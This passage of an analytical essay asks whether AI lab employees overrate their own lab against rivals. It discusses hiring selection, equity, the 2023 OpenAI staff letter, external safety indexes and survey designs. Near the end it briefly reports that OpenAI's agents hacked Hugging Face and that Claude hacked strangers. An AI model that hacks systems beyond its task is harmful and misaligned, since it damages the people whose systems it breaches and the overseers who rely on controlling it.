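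*Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026) suggests what standard the staff might be using. Ivan Vendrov, who was at Anthropic about three years earlier, thinks that people there will generally do whatever increases the company's power as long as it doesn't make them look like the bad guys, or at least no worse than Altman. He thinks they sincerely want to look good to themselves, to each other and to history, and he says the company has made serious sacrifices for this. The essay is partly storytelling, with an imagined scene of the founders deciding to leave OpenAI, so it is better as a hypothesis than as evidence. But if the staff do measure the company against Altman, the standard becomes easier to meet the worse they think of him.

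Altman mattered to the founders. In 赵's Chinese profile, *他预言AI将毁灭人类，却仍在全力建造它*, a person who was often in contact with them at the time says that fear of him held the early group together and became a rallying cry. The Information reported, in a piece translated into Chinese as Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), that some people inside Anthropic joked that Amodei had "Sama derangement syndrome", after Altman's nickname. The joke suggests that these people did not entirely share Amodei's obsession.

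The founders' distrust may also have been justified. Sutskever, who stayed at OpenAI when they left, later voted to remove Altman. He had no need to defend Anthropic's existence, so the incentive Zarkesh describes can't explain his vote.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind seems to have published an account as detailed as Zarkesh's of how trust in their lab affected their view of its rivals. There are hints of something similar in Altman's early email to Musk and in Hassabis's attempt to keep Sutskever at Google. But Altman was trying to persuade a funder and Hassabis a researcher, and neither case shows what ordinary staff believed.

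More recent evidence about OpenAI suggests less unity. A commentator quoted on Molly White's website, under *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, argues that Anthropic sincerely believes it is the only company sufficiently concerned about superintelligence, whereas OpenAI was divided by internal conflict in the years after it released ChatGPT. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. This is the reverse of what Anthropic's founders thought about OpenAI. Adler now helps run an organization that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so loyalty to OpenAI is unlikely to explain his remark.

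*OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarizes an Axios report that drew on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. According to the report, employees at both labs worried that internal models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and had begun to suspect that their leaders cared too much about winning. This is evidence against the claim that lab staff are uniformly confident in their employer. But an employee can distrust the leadership and still think that every other lab is worse, so these doubts don't show how employees compare their own lab with its rivals.

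### At most one lab can be the most trustworthy

One argument for bias doesn't depend on anyone's testimony. Suppose that the staff of *n* labs each believe their own lab is the most trustworthy. At most one lab can be, so at least *n* − 1 groups are wrong. If the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all believed it, at least four of the five groups would be wrong, and all five would be if two labs tied for first place.

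The argument doesn't show which group is right, and *n* counts only the labs whose staff hold the belief. If only Anthropic's staff thought so highly of their employer, *n* would be one and nobody would have to be wrong.

Insiders' confidence in their own lab can also come from error rather than favoritism. If five equally careful labs each take ten precautions and make four of them public, staff who count the precautions they know about will find ten at their own lab and four at each of the others. All five groups will then rank their own lab first, even without any loyalty to it. This is still bad reasoning, because people who know how much their own lab keeps private should expect other labs to do the same. They also see their own lab's private failures, which should lower their estimate of it.

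One reply is that the groups mean different things by "trustworthy". Anthropic's staff may have in mind a willingness to hold back a dangerous model. Vendrov suspects that OpenAI's real agenda is closer to empowering individuals, and Musk said that xAI's curiosity about the universe would make its AI safe. Each lab could come first by its own measure. But people who compare groups tend to choose qualities on which their own does well, as the psychology students did when they compared themselves with art and physics students, so favoritism could influence the choice of measure. The labs also disagree on the practical question of who should be in front when AI becomes dangerous, and they can't all be right.

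The other, stronger reply is that staff may believe only that their lab is better than whoever would replace it. This is roughly why Carlsmith was willing to join Anthropic, and it can be true of several labs at once. Suppose there are three labs, and the chance of disaster is 10 percent if A leads, 12 percent if B does and 20 percent if C does. If one lab withdraws, each of the other two is equally likely to take its place.

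| Lab | Risk if it leads | Average risk if the others replace it | Better than its replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 16% | Yes |
| B | 12% | 15% | Yes |
| C | 20% | 11% | No |

The staff of A and B are both right, but C's staff are wrong, because the worst lab can't be better than any mixture of the others. The number of groups that must be wrong therefore falls from *n* − 1 to one, or to zero if the replacement would be a newcomer worse than all three.

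This removes most of the force of the consistency argument, but the weaker belief also justifies less. Several labs could each be better than their replacements, and the world could still be safer if they all slowed down. Staff also have to estimate how bad the replacement would be, and Zarkesh thinks their situation distorts that judgment.

### Why the origin of a belief does not settle its truth

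The main objection to this view is that explaining why people believe something doesn't show that the belief is false. Assuming that it does is known as the genetic fallacy. For example, Anthropic's staff would have a motive to think OpenAI reckless whether or not it was.

*Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* criticizes a lab without making this mistake. The critic guesses that Anthropic employees have biased reasons for thinking the risk is low. But after years of arguing with them, the critic had found it harder than expected to make a decisive case, and decided that the arguments themselves needed answering. One disagreement was over the chance that making superintelligence safe would require a pause of ten years or more. The critic put it at 15 percent and Anthropic's Zac Hatfield-Dodds at about 5 percent, and both thought the difference mattered to what Anthropic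 should do. Evidence about how hard the technical problem is could narrow that gap, whatever led each of them to their estimate.

Bias reduces how much outsiders can learn from what insiders believe. Suppose an outsider starts with a 20 percent chance that a particular lab is the most careful of five. Impartial staff might rank their lab first 90 percent of the time if it was the most careful and 20 percent of the time if it wasn't. Learning that they ranked it first would then raise the outsider's estimate to 53 percent. If loyalty raised the second figure from 20 to 80 percent, the estimate would rise only to 22 percent. In this invented example, discovering the bias should return the outsider to about 20 percent, but gives them no reason to go lower. To decide whether the lab is more careful, they would need evidence that doesn't depend on the staff's opinion.

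### How leaving may shape a leaver's judgment

Zarkesh's testimony needs the same scrutiny. Someone who resigns has a decision to justify, just as someone who stays does, and it is more comfortable to have left a harmful company than a good one. He already had reservations when he left, but he became much surer of some of them during hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists covering the industry. He may have corrected a bias, or he may have absorbed the views of new acquaintances, many of whom had their own reasons to criticize Anthropic. He also says few people leave the company, so those who do are probably unusual.

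Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote when he resigned that neither was acting responsibly (Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). But Zarkesh's claim that rivals have come to share Anthropic's concerns also has support from inside a rival. Fortune (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called racing toward self-improving AI risky and favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Saying so is much easier for a company than slowing down, so an Anthropic employee could reasonably wait to see what OpenAI does.

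Disappointment may have affected Zarkesh too. *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (新智元, 2026) reports that he had expected Anthropic to be the most mature adult in the room when AGI arrived and to unite the industry around safety. Almost any company would fall short of those hopes. He thinks many of Anthropic's warnings came true but that it failed to turn its foresight into goodwill, and he wants Amodei and Altman to talk more. In his letter, he makes a good case that Anthropic's staff underrate OpenAI, but he never claims that OpenAI is more careful.

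## The view that pay, hiring and ordinary employment explain it better

Many safety researchers thought well of their lab before they applied, so hiring may explain much of the confidence that Zarkesh attributes to a need to justify one's work. Pay may explain some of the rest. Many other employees may have no such confidence, because they took the job for ordinary reasons and never decided which lab ought to lead.

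### Hiring people who already agree

A company can end up with a sincerely mistaken staff through hiring alone, without changing anyone's mind. In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Vojta Kovarik gives the example of a project with a 10 percent chance of destroying the world. People's estimates of that chance vary at random. If the company hires only those who think the chance is acceptably low, its whole staff will honestly believe the project is worth the risk. Kovarik expects such effects to be mostly unplanned, and presents the example as a possibility rather than a finding.

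Something similar can happen when candidates choose between labs. Suppose five labs are equally careful and all deserve 50 points out of 100. Candidates can't see this, so their impressions of each lab vary independently around 50, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If everyone joins the lab that impresses them most, new employees will on average give their own lab about 62 points and the other four about 47. Staff at all five labs will rank their own first on the day they arrive, before loyalty or pay has had time to affect them.

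Salary, colleagues and chance encounters also influence real job candidates. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), Vendrov recalls hesitating in 2022 between a job at Anthropic and a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team. He made up his mind when an Anthropic co-founder told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him. Vendrov doesn't mention comparing the two labs' safety records.

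At OpenAI, much of the selection seems to come from people staying away. A researcher there who posts as leogao commented under Kovarik's essay that selective hiring is "very real", that many people who worry about AI causing human extinction refuse to join, and that those inside who care a lot often become very stressed and leave. Another commenter suspected the company of deliberately filtering out people with strong views on safety. leogao knew of only one person who had arguably lost a job for acting on such views, in complicated circumstances, and thought most of the others left because they felt sidelined or unhappy. Either way, the people who remain will be less worried than those who left. They might therefore be comfortable at OpenAI, but they have no particular reason to think it safer than Anthropic.

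### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic selects for values openly. All of its candidates go through a "culture interview" with an employee the company has nominated for the task, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety and revenue, perhaps because interviewers work from suggestions rather than a script. Interviewers also ask candidates about a moral quandary they have faced. On the anonymous workplace site Blind, one person said they had admitted they would not be happy with worthless stock, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. A hiring manager described the process to an unsuccessful candidate as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview", according to the Washington Post article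 quoted by Slashdot.

If the interview works, it turns away the people who care most about money, which weakens the case that Anthropic's staff are defending their money. But candidates can learn the right answers. Mills notes that some pay thousands of dollars for coaching or mock interviews, and that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. The reported questions also concern what a candidate would give up for safety, and none is about whether OpenAI is reckless. They could still contribute to bias indirectly by selecting altruists, who, according to Zarkesh, have the most need to think badly of rivals.

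Even when Anthropic had only about forty employees, its screening did not produce complete agreement. Vendrov remembers someone saying at lunch that they were all there because they were worried about existential risk. A teammate answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it, and there was an awkward pause. Vendrov had doubts within weeks of starting but suppressed them, because his colleagues were brilliant and he couldn't win the arguments. Selection can't explain that, because he was adjusting to the group after he had joined it, although he was probably also right to take good arguments seriously.

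### A job like any other

leogao guesses that the vast majority of OpenAI's employees don't regard extinction from AI as a serious possibility, and that perhaps most don't really take artificial general intelligence seriously either. When another commenter called this insane, leogao replied that for most people a job is just a job. They care about money, pleasant coworkers and their families, much as an average Amazon employee has no strong opinion on the future of delivery drones. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year that leogao had been there. New arrivals from Google and Amazon tended to cluster together and keep their old habits, forming what leogao called "googletowns" and "amazontowns".

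Anthropic has grown even faster. It had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026), and about 5,300 by September 2026. Former employees told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Amodei said in February 2026 that he spends a third, or maybe 40 percent, of his time on keeping the culture good. This fits leogao's remark that any company with more than ten people needs constant effort to maintain its culture.

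leogao's account is one employee's impression of a large company, and it mostly concerns people outside safety research. Indifference can't explain why a safety researcher feels confident in a lab. It does mean that the average opinion of a lab's staff may say little about its safety team. It also suggests that employees have less need of a flattering comparison than Zarkesh thinks. leogao says that people at OpenAI do justify their work by arguing that someone else would do it if they didn't, or that another company would if OpenAI stopped. Someone who believes this can work at any lab without thinking it better than the others.

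### What shares do to an opinion

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held around 1.8 billion stock options at an average price of $2.91, plus over 1.1 billion in other forms of equity compensation, together worth more than $270 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. Outside estimates suggest that nearly every employee was a millionaire on paper, and that up to 2,800 of them had more than $10 million. Some people at OpenAI have similar fortunes. Joshua Achiam, who has worked on safety there for years, confirmed in court that his stake was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026).

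An employee with $10 million in shares loses $1 million if the price falls by a tenth. That is a good reason to want the company to succeed and to keep quiet about its faults, but a weaker reason to believe the company is careful, since one employee's private beliefs hardly affect the share price. Money changes beliefs only if people drift toward the opinion that suits them, and Zarkesh thinks altruism causes the same drift.

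The effect of money should also shrink as people get richer. leogao thinks that many senior people at OpenAI are no longer driven by financial gain, and that very capable people who mainly want money leave after a few years to retire or start a company. Fore (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Vendrov says that a recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his equity, and that it was somewhat unclear whether the job depended on it. Such pledges reduce the selfish motive, but a donor who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want the shares to rise.

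### The OpenAI staff letter

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They demanded that the board resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman, who had lost his board seat. Altman returned as chief executive within days.

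Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* prints the letter in full, and it reads like a statement of organizational identification. The signatories say "we" throughout, claim the company's models and its influence on safety norms as their own work, and call OpenAI "the company we work for and cherish". They treat the firing as an injury to themselves. Sutskever also signed, although he had voted for the firing. He wrote that he had never meant to harm OpenAI and loved everything they had built together. Loyalty explains this tone, and it could explain why people were angry with a board that had given them no written evidence for its allegations.

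It is less clear what they were loyal to. People who identified with OpenAI as an institution would be unlikely to threaten to leave en masse for Microsoft, but people who identified with their colleagues and with Altman might. This fits Riketta and van Dick's finding that employees are usually more attached to their workgroup than to the organization. The signatories also complained that the board had said letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Whatever the merits of its decision, the board ran the nonprofit on which OpenAI had originally based its claim to public trust, and nearly all the staff now wanted the board gone.

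Money explains the timing better, because employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, reported that the sale was due to close in early December, that no money had changed hands, and that the deal was almost certain to fail without Altman. Thrive Capital, which was leading the purchase, was going ahead on the assumption that he could be persuaded to return, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Shontell also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the staff letter, which makes its wording weaker evidence of what the staff felt.

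This view also better explains the threat to join Microsoft. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarizes a Business Insider report in which current and former staff called the threat a bluff. A typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years, and one employee doubted that Microsoft would make up for lost shares. Another didn't think Altman was the best chief executive but pointed to the millions of dollars at stake. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* concludes that a vast majority of employees preferred a more conventional startup, partly because it would make their equity valuable.

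OpenAI rejects this interpretation. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, its lawyers wrote that there was "zero support" for calling the revolt a cash grab and no reason to doubt the employees' sincerity. The lawyers were right that money was unlikely to be the only motive, but the employees quoted by Business Insider are some evidence that it was one of them. Staff also had other offers. Fortune (2023) reported that Salesforce said it would match the full cash and equity pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, though this probably would not have covered the gains they expected on shares they already had.

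Some employees also told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. A missing name is conspicuous once most of one's colleagues have signed a letter calling for the boss's return. Anyone who wanted to keep a job they liked had a reason to sign too. Because 97 percent of the staff signed, comparing signers with non-signers reveals little about why people signed. It would help to know whether employees with little equity signed as early and as willingly as those with a lot, but the total doesn't show that. The letter also doesn't show that its signatories thought OpenAI was more careful than Google or Anthropic.

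### Where the three views disagree

Cases in which loyalty, money and knowledge favor different positions are more informative. Fortune (2025) reported one when twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, said that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won, so simple self-interest can't explain why he joined the request. But OpenAI pointed out that some of the twelve now worked at Anthropic, so loyalty to Anthropic might have replaced loyalty to OpenAI for some of them.

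The table lists each view's predictions, with other influences held constant. Pay and hiring lead to different predictions, and separating the effect of hiring from bias statistically requires a record of people's opinions from before they joined the lab.

| Group | Confidence is warranted | In-group favoritism | Pay, hiring and ordinary employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hires, before and after joining | Opinion changes only with what they learn inside | Opinion rises after joining, even without new evidence | Opinion is high before joining; later it rises only with their financial stake |
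| Staff without equity | As confident as equally informed colleagues with equity | As confident as colleagues who identify equally strongly | Less confident, unless the lab hired them for their views |
| People who move between labs | They rank the two labs the same way before and after, unless they learn something new | They come to favor the new lab after the move | They favor the new lab before the move, or once they hold its shares |
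| People who leave | They keep their opinion, unless new evidence made them leave | Their opinion falls as their attachment fades | Those who had doubts leave; the others become more critical after selling their shares |

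## Whether insiders rate their own lab above outsiders' ratings

Researchers could test several of these predictions by asking each lab's staff and a panel of outsiders to rate every lab's safety. Outsiders have graded the labs several times, and AI staff have answered questions about their own employers in a few surveys, but no published study appears to include both. Other surveys sort experts' estimates of AI risk by employer, but those estimates concern how dangerous the technology is, not which lab is the most careful.

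The simplest measure would be the difference between insiders' and outsiders' ratings of the same lab. This difference can mislead because some groups rate every lab generously or harshly.

### Separating favoritism from quality

Call the average rating that the staff of lab *i* give to lab *j* r_ij. A simple model treats it as a sum:

r_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + g, with g included only if i = j

Here μ is the general level of the ratings, a_i is how generous lab *i*'s staff are as raters, and b_j is how good lab *j* looks to raters in general. The last term, g, estimates favoritism as the extra points people give a lab because it is their own. The ratings below, out of 10, are invented.

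| Raters | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's staff | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| B's staff | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| C's staff | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Outside panel | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The three ratings that staff give their own lab are 8, 7 and 6, with a mean of 7. The six ratings they give other labs have a mean of 5. Every lab and every group of staff has equal weight in both means, so subtracting the second mean from the first cancels out differences in quality and generosity and leaves g = 2.

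If we exclude staff ratings of their own lab, A still ranks first, with a 6 from every rater, compared with 5 for B and 4 for C. A's staff are therefore right that their lab leads, but they put it three points ahead of B, while the other ratings put it one point ahead. B's staff wrongly rank their own lab first, and C's staff rate theirs level with A. Even the best lab's staff can make a serious mistake, because the case for racing depends on the size of the lead as well as on who is ahead.

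The model is a simplified form of the social relations model, which the psychologist David Kenny and his colleagues developed around 1980 for groups whose members all rate each other. Kenny's model splits each rating into a perceiver effect (how the rater sees people in general), a target effect (how people in general see the person rated) and a relationship effect (whatever is particular to that pair). In these terms, g is a relationship effect between staff and the lab they work for.

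In 2004 Virginia Kwan, Kenny and others used the model to measure how far people overrate themselves. Some earlier researchers had compared people's self-ratings with their ratings of others. In the example, this method gives 3.5 points of favoritism for A's staff and only 0.5 for C's, so people look more biased simply because they work at a better lab. Other researchers had used the rating gap, comparing people's self-ratings with the ratings they got from others. This gives the right answer of 2 for all three labs, but only because all the raters are equally generous. If B's staff marked every lab one point lower, their rating gap would fall to 1, but the model would still give 2 because they would favor their own lab as much as before.

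With an outside panel, researchers could estimate favoritism at a single lab by taking its staff's rating gap for their own lab and subtracting their average gap for the others. Suppose A's staff had rated the three labs 6, 3 and 2. Their gap for their own lab would be zero because they agreed with the panel, but their favoritism would still be 2 because they rated each rival two points below the panel's rating. One would expect this pattern if Zarkesh is right that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors. A survey that asked people only about their own employer would miss it.

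### What else could raise the estimate

Staff may have good reason to rate their lab higher than outsiders do, because they know about precautions it has never made public. Outsiders depend on what the lab lets them see. Karl Koch, who founded a nonprofit that supports people who want to report problems at AI companies, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, gives an example in an opinion piece with two co-authors, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). They write that OpenAI fired three safety researchers weeks after Altman had praised the idea of giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. One of the three had been a point of contact for an evaluator. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say they did not go beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Whoever is right, staff who have watched colleagues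 lose their jobs this way will probably tell evaluators less.

Inside information can also give employees reasons to rate their lab lower. Some of the employees interviewed by Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, were worried about unreleased models. But employees don't know everything about their own company. According to AIWI's *Call on AI companies: publish your whistleblowing policies*, many of the current and former insiders it interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's system for reporting concerns, and one found it uncomfortable even to ask about it. An employee who doesn't know how the company treats people who object might still sincerely rate its safety highly.

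Hiring would raise g as well. In the earlier example of five equally careful labs, candidates' choices of lab alone produced a g of about 15 points out of 100 before anyone started work.

Raters may mean different things by "safe", as they may by "trustworthy". Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A model could do very well on it even if its developer had no plan for controlling more powerful systems. Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by asking about something specific, such as how likely each lab is to delay a profitable model for three months if tests showed it could help someone make a biological weapon.

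### Studies that could tell the causes apart

Researchers could separate selection from later influences by surveying people before and after they join a lab. Suppose lab A's future employees favor it by one point when they apply and by two points after a year there. Selection would then account for half of the final figure, and loyalty, pay or new information could explain the other half. Researchers could also survey the same people after they accept the job but before their first day. They would already have a reason to feel loyal to the lab, and perhaps a promise of shares, but would have seen little of its private work. If their opinion of the lab had already risen by then, inside information would be an unlikely explanation.

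People with offers from several labs would make a better comparison than employees in general. They have passed each lab's screening, so differences in whom the labs want to hire can't explain why those who choose lab A rate it higher than those who choose lab B do, though their own earlier preferences still could. The most useful cases would be people who rated two labs equally and then chose one for an unrelated reason, such as a partner's job in the same city. If they favored their new employer a few months later, selection could not be the cause. There can't be many such people, and researchers might need years and the labs' help to find enough of them.

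Former employees keep much of what they learned but no longer belong to the lab. If their opinion of it stays high, that opinion probably rests on more than membership. However, some still own shares, and many left because they were disappointed. People who moved away for family reasons would be more informative than people who resigned in protest. Researchers would have to question them before their knowledge went out of date.

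Another method is to swap the labs' names. Researchers could describe an invented decision, such as cutting the testing of a new model from six weeks to two, and tell a random half of A's staff that A made it and the other half that B did. The two halves would on average know the same things and have joined for the same reasons, so any difference in their ratings would come from the name. The difference could still be reasonable, because someone who knows that A usually tests thoroughly has grounds to assume there was a good reason for the cut. Researchers should therefore run the same experiment on B's staff. If each group excuses its own lab and blames the other for the same decision, the labs' records can't justify both reactions.

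Forecasts would help distinguish inside knowledge from favoritism. Researchers could ask staff to estimate the chance that each lab will, for example, publish a risk report on the day it releases its next major model. Inside knowledge should make staff more accurate about their own lab than about others, while favoritism should make them too optimistic about it. The researchers would know which had happened within a year or so.

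### How outsiders grade the labs

Outsiders' ratings are much easier to find. The broadest is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and how it protects whistleblowers. Most of the evidence came from company documents, benchmark results and press reports. The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered.

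Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford. They used American letter grades, from F (0) to A+ (4.3), and graded against an absolute standard rather than ranking the companies. Each expert graded only some domains and chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains. It had used much the same method for the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, with eight experts, 35 indicators and eight companies.

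| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) |

Anthropic came first in both editions, as it had in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute scored it 0.54 points above OpenAI. Its lead was 0.36 points in December 2025 and 0.38 in July 2026. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score dropped by only 0.03. The gaps lower in the ranking are much larger, with OpenAI 1.63 points ahead of xAI in the latest edition. These ratings strongly support an Anthropic employee who thinks the company is more careful than xAI, but they give much less support to one who thinks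 OpenAI is reckless by comparison.

Existential safety, the domain closest to what worries many safety researchers, covers companies' plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ for it, Google DeepMind got a D and every other company failed. Anthropic's overall lead comes from other domains, especially governance, where it got a B and OpenAI got a C. The index also criticizes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

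### Objections to the index

The panel relies mainly on public evidence, so a careful but secretive lab would score badly. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor transparency, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. As a rough check, recalculating the overall scores from the July 2026 letter grades without the information-sharing domain leaves the top three companies in the same order and barely changes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. But the other five domains also depend on what companies disclose, so this only partly corrects for differences in disclosure.

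The institute also accepts that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe from outside but which employees see every day. If Anthropic's staff rated their lab above the panel's C+, they might be biased, or they might be right about something the panel could not see. The same would be true of staff at OpenAI or xAI.

Ratings based only on a company's documents can be too favorable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' written safety policies. It gives xAI 75 percent for a culture of speaking up, based on a few lines about anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection. Seven months later, the July 2026 index found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

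The choice of experts is open to criticism too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panelists share its concerns. General pessimism would lower every company's grade without changing the order, as a harsh rater does in the model, but a preference for companies that talk about catastrophe would change the order. The index rewards such talk. Its indicators include whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge extreme risks and whether the company has endorsed the institute's own call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

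Outsiders can have loyalties too. The institute says it chose panelists without conflicts of interest, but one of them, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, where Nathan Calvin, a critic of Amodei, works. This connection gives little reason to suspect a bias toward Anthropic, which still ranked first.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models openly, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral also considers it risky to let a handful of companies decide privately what is safe for everyone. The dispute is partly about what safety means, and better evidence about Mistral's precautions would not settle it.

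Insiders' and outsiders' ratings may not be independent. The Future of Life Institute wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies, and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its questionnaire was already affecting discussions inside the companies. Anthropic's staff may have become more confident because they know their company came first. The grades are also somewhat out of date, because the panel considered evidence only up to June 3, 2026. It could not consider the July incident in which, Koch recounts, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

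### What staff have told surveys

The most relevant survey of insiders won't show whether they favor their own lab, because it does not compare or rank companies. AIWI has invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer anonymous questions that it developed with Coventry University. The survey asks what concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their company handles complaints. AIWI tells participants that it makes no comparisons between companies, which probably encourages honest answers because they can't make an employer look better or worse than its rivals. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not appear to have done so as of December 2026.

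In an earlier AIWI survey, about half of the respondents were not confident they could tell whether something they had observed was a serious cause for concern, according to *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview with Koch on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. People who answer a whistleblowing charity's questions may be more worried than their colleagues, so this figure may not apply to lab staff in general. Still, it is a reason not to assume that insiders' access to private information always makes them better judges.

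Staff may also hide their doubts. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent said they feared losing equity. Respondents were AI workers in general and answered about their own employers, so the survey can't be used to compare frontier labs. But people who keep quiet in meetings might also rate their employer higher than they believe it deserves if they suspect that someone could trace their answers, and researchers would then mistake their caution for favoritism.

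*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses the same problem for auditors who interview lab staff. It notes that employees may censor themselves when everyone gains from releasing a model or from a rise in the company's value. It recommends interviewing staff privately, giving them good reason to believe the interviews are anonymous, and explaining clearly what their confidentiality agreements allow them to say. These steps would also be useful in a survey of how labs rate each other.

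Such a survey could use the grading sheets that the Future of Life Institute publishes from its expert panel. Researchers could ask staff at several labs to grade every company from those sheets, on the same scale and in the same six domains. Staff could then grade their own lab again, using what they know privately. The difference between the two grades would show how much they think private information raises their lab's grade. Comparing their first grades with the panel's would give an estimate of g that depends much less on private information or on the meaning of "safe", though it would still include the effects of hiring.

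## Whether insiders judge rivals by a different standard

Staff at two labs could read the same facts about every company and still disagree about what they mean. They may attribute their own lab's broken promise to the pressure it was under, but conclude that a rival that broke one never meant to keep it. Psychologists have studied this habit in several ways, and the labs have made enough similar decisions to allow some rough comparisons.

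### Circumstances for us, character for them

In *The Ultimate Attribution Error* (1979), the American social psychologist Thomas Pettigrew proposed that prejudiced people attribute bad behavior by members of another group to their character and explain away good behavior. They can do this by treating the person as an exception, or by crediting luck, unusual effort or the situation.

Pettigrew drew on a study by Donald Taylor and Vaishna Jaggi (1974), who asked Hindu office clerks in southern India to explain people's behavior in short scenarios, such as a shopkeeper who treats a customer generously or cheats him. When the person was Hindu, the clerks mostly attributed good behavior to his character and bad behavior to outside causes. When he was Muslim, they tended to do the reverse.

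Miles Hewstone reviewed 19 studies of this kind in 1990. He found support for the general pattern, including a tendency to attribute another group's failures to lack of ability and its successes to luck, effort or an easy task. But the effects often appeared for only some kinds of explanation. In a study he ran with Colleen Ward, Malays favored their own group, but ethnic Chinese in Malaysia did not. The bias therefore seems to depend on the relationship between the groups, so researchers can't assume it is equally strong at every lab.

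In its letter to Congress about the incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers, Anthropic gave an explanation of the kind Pettigrew described. According to the list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". This explanation blames the failure on circumstances rather than on the model's character. It may have been correct, although Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

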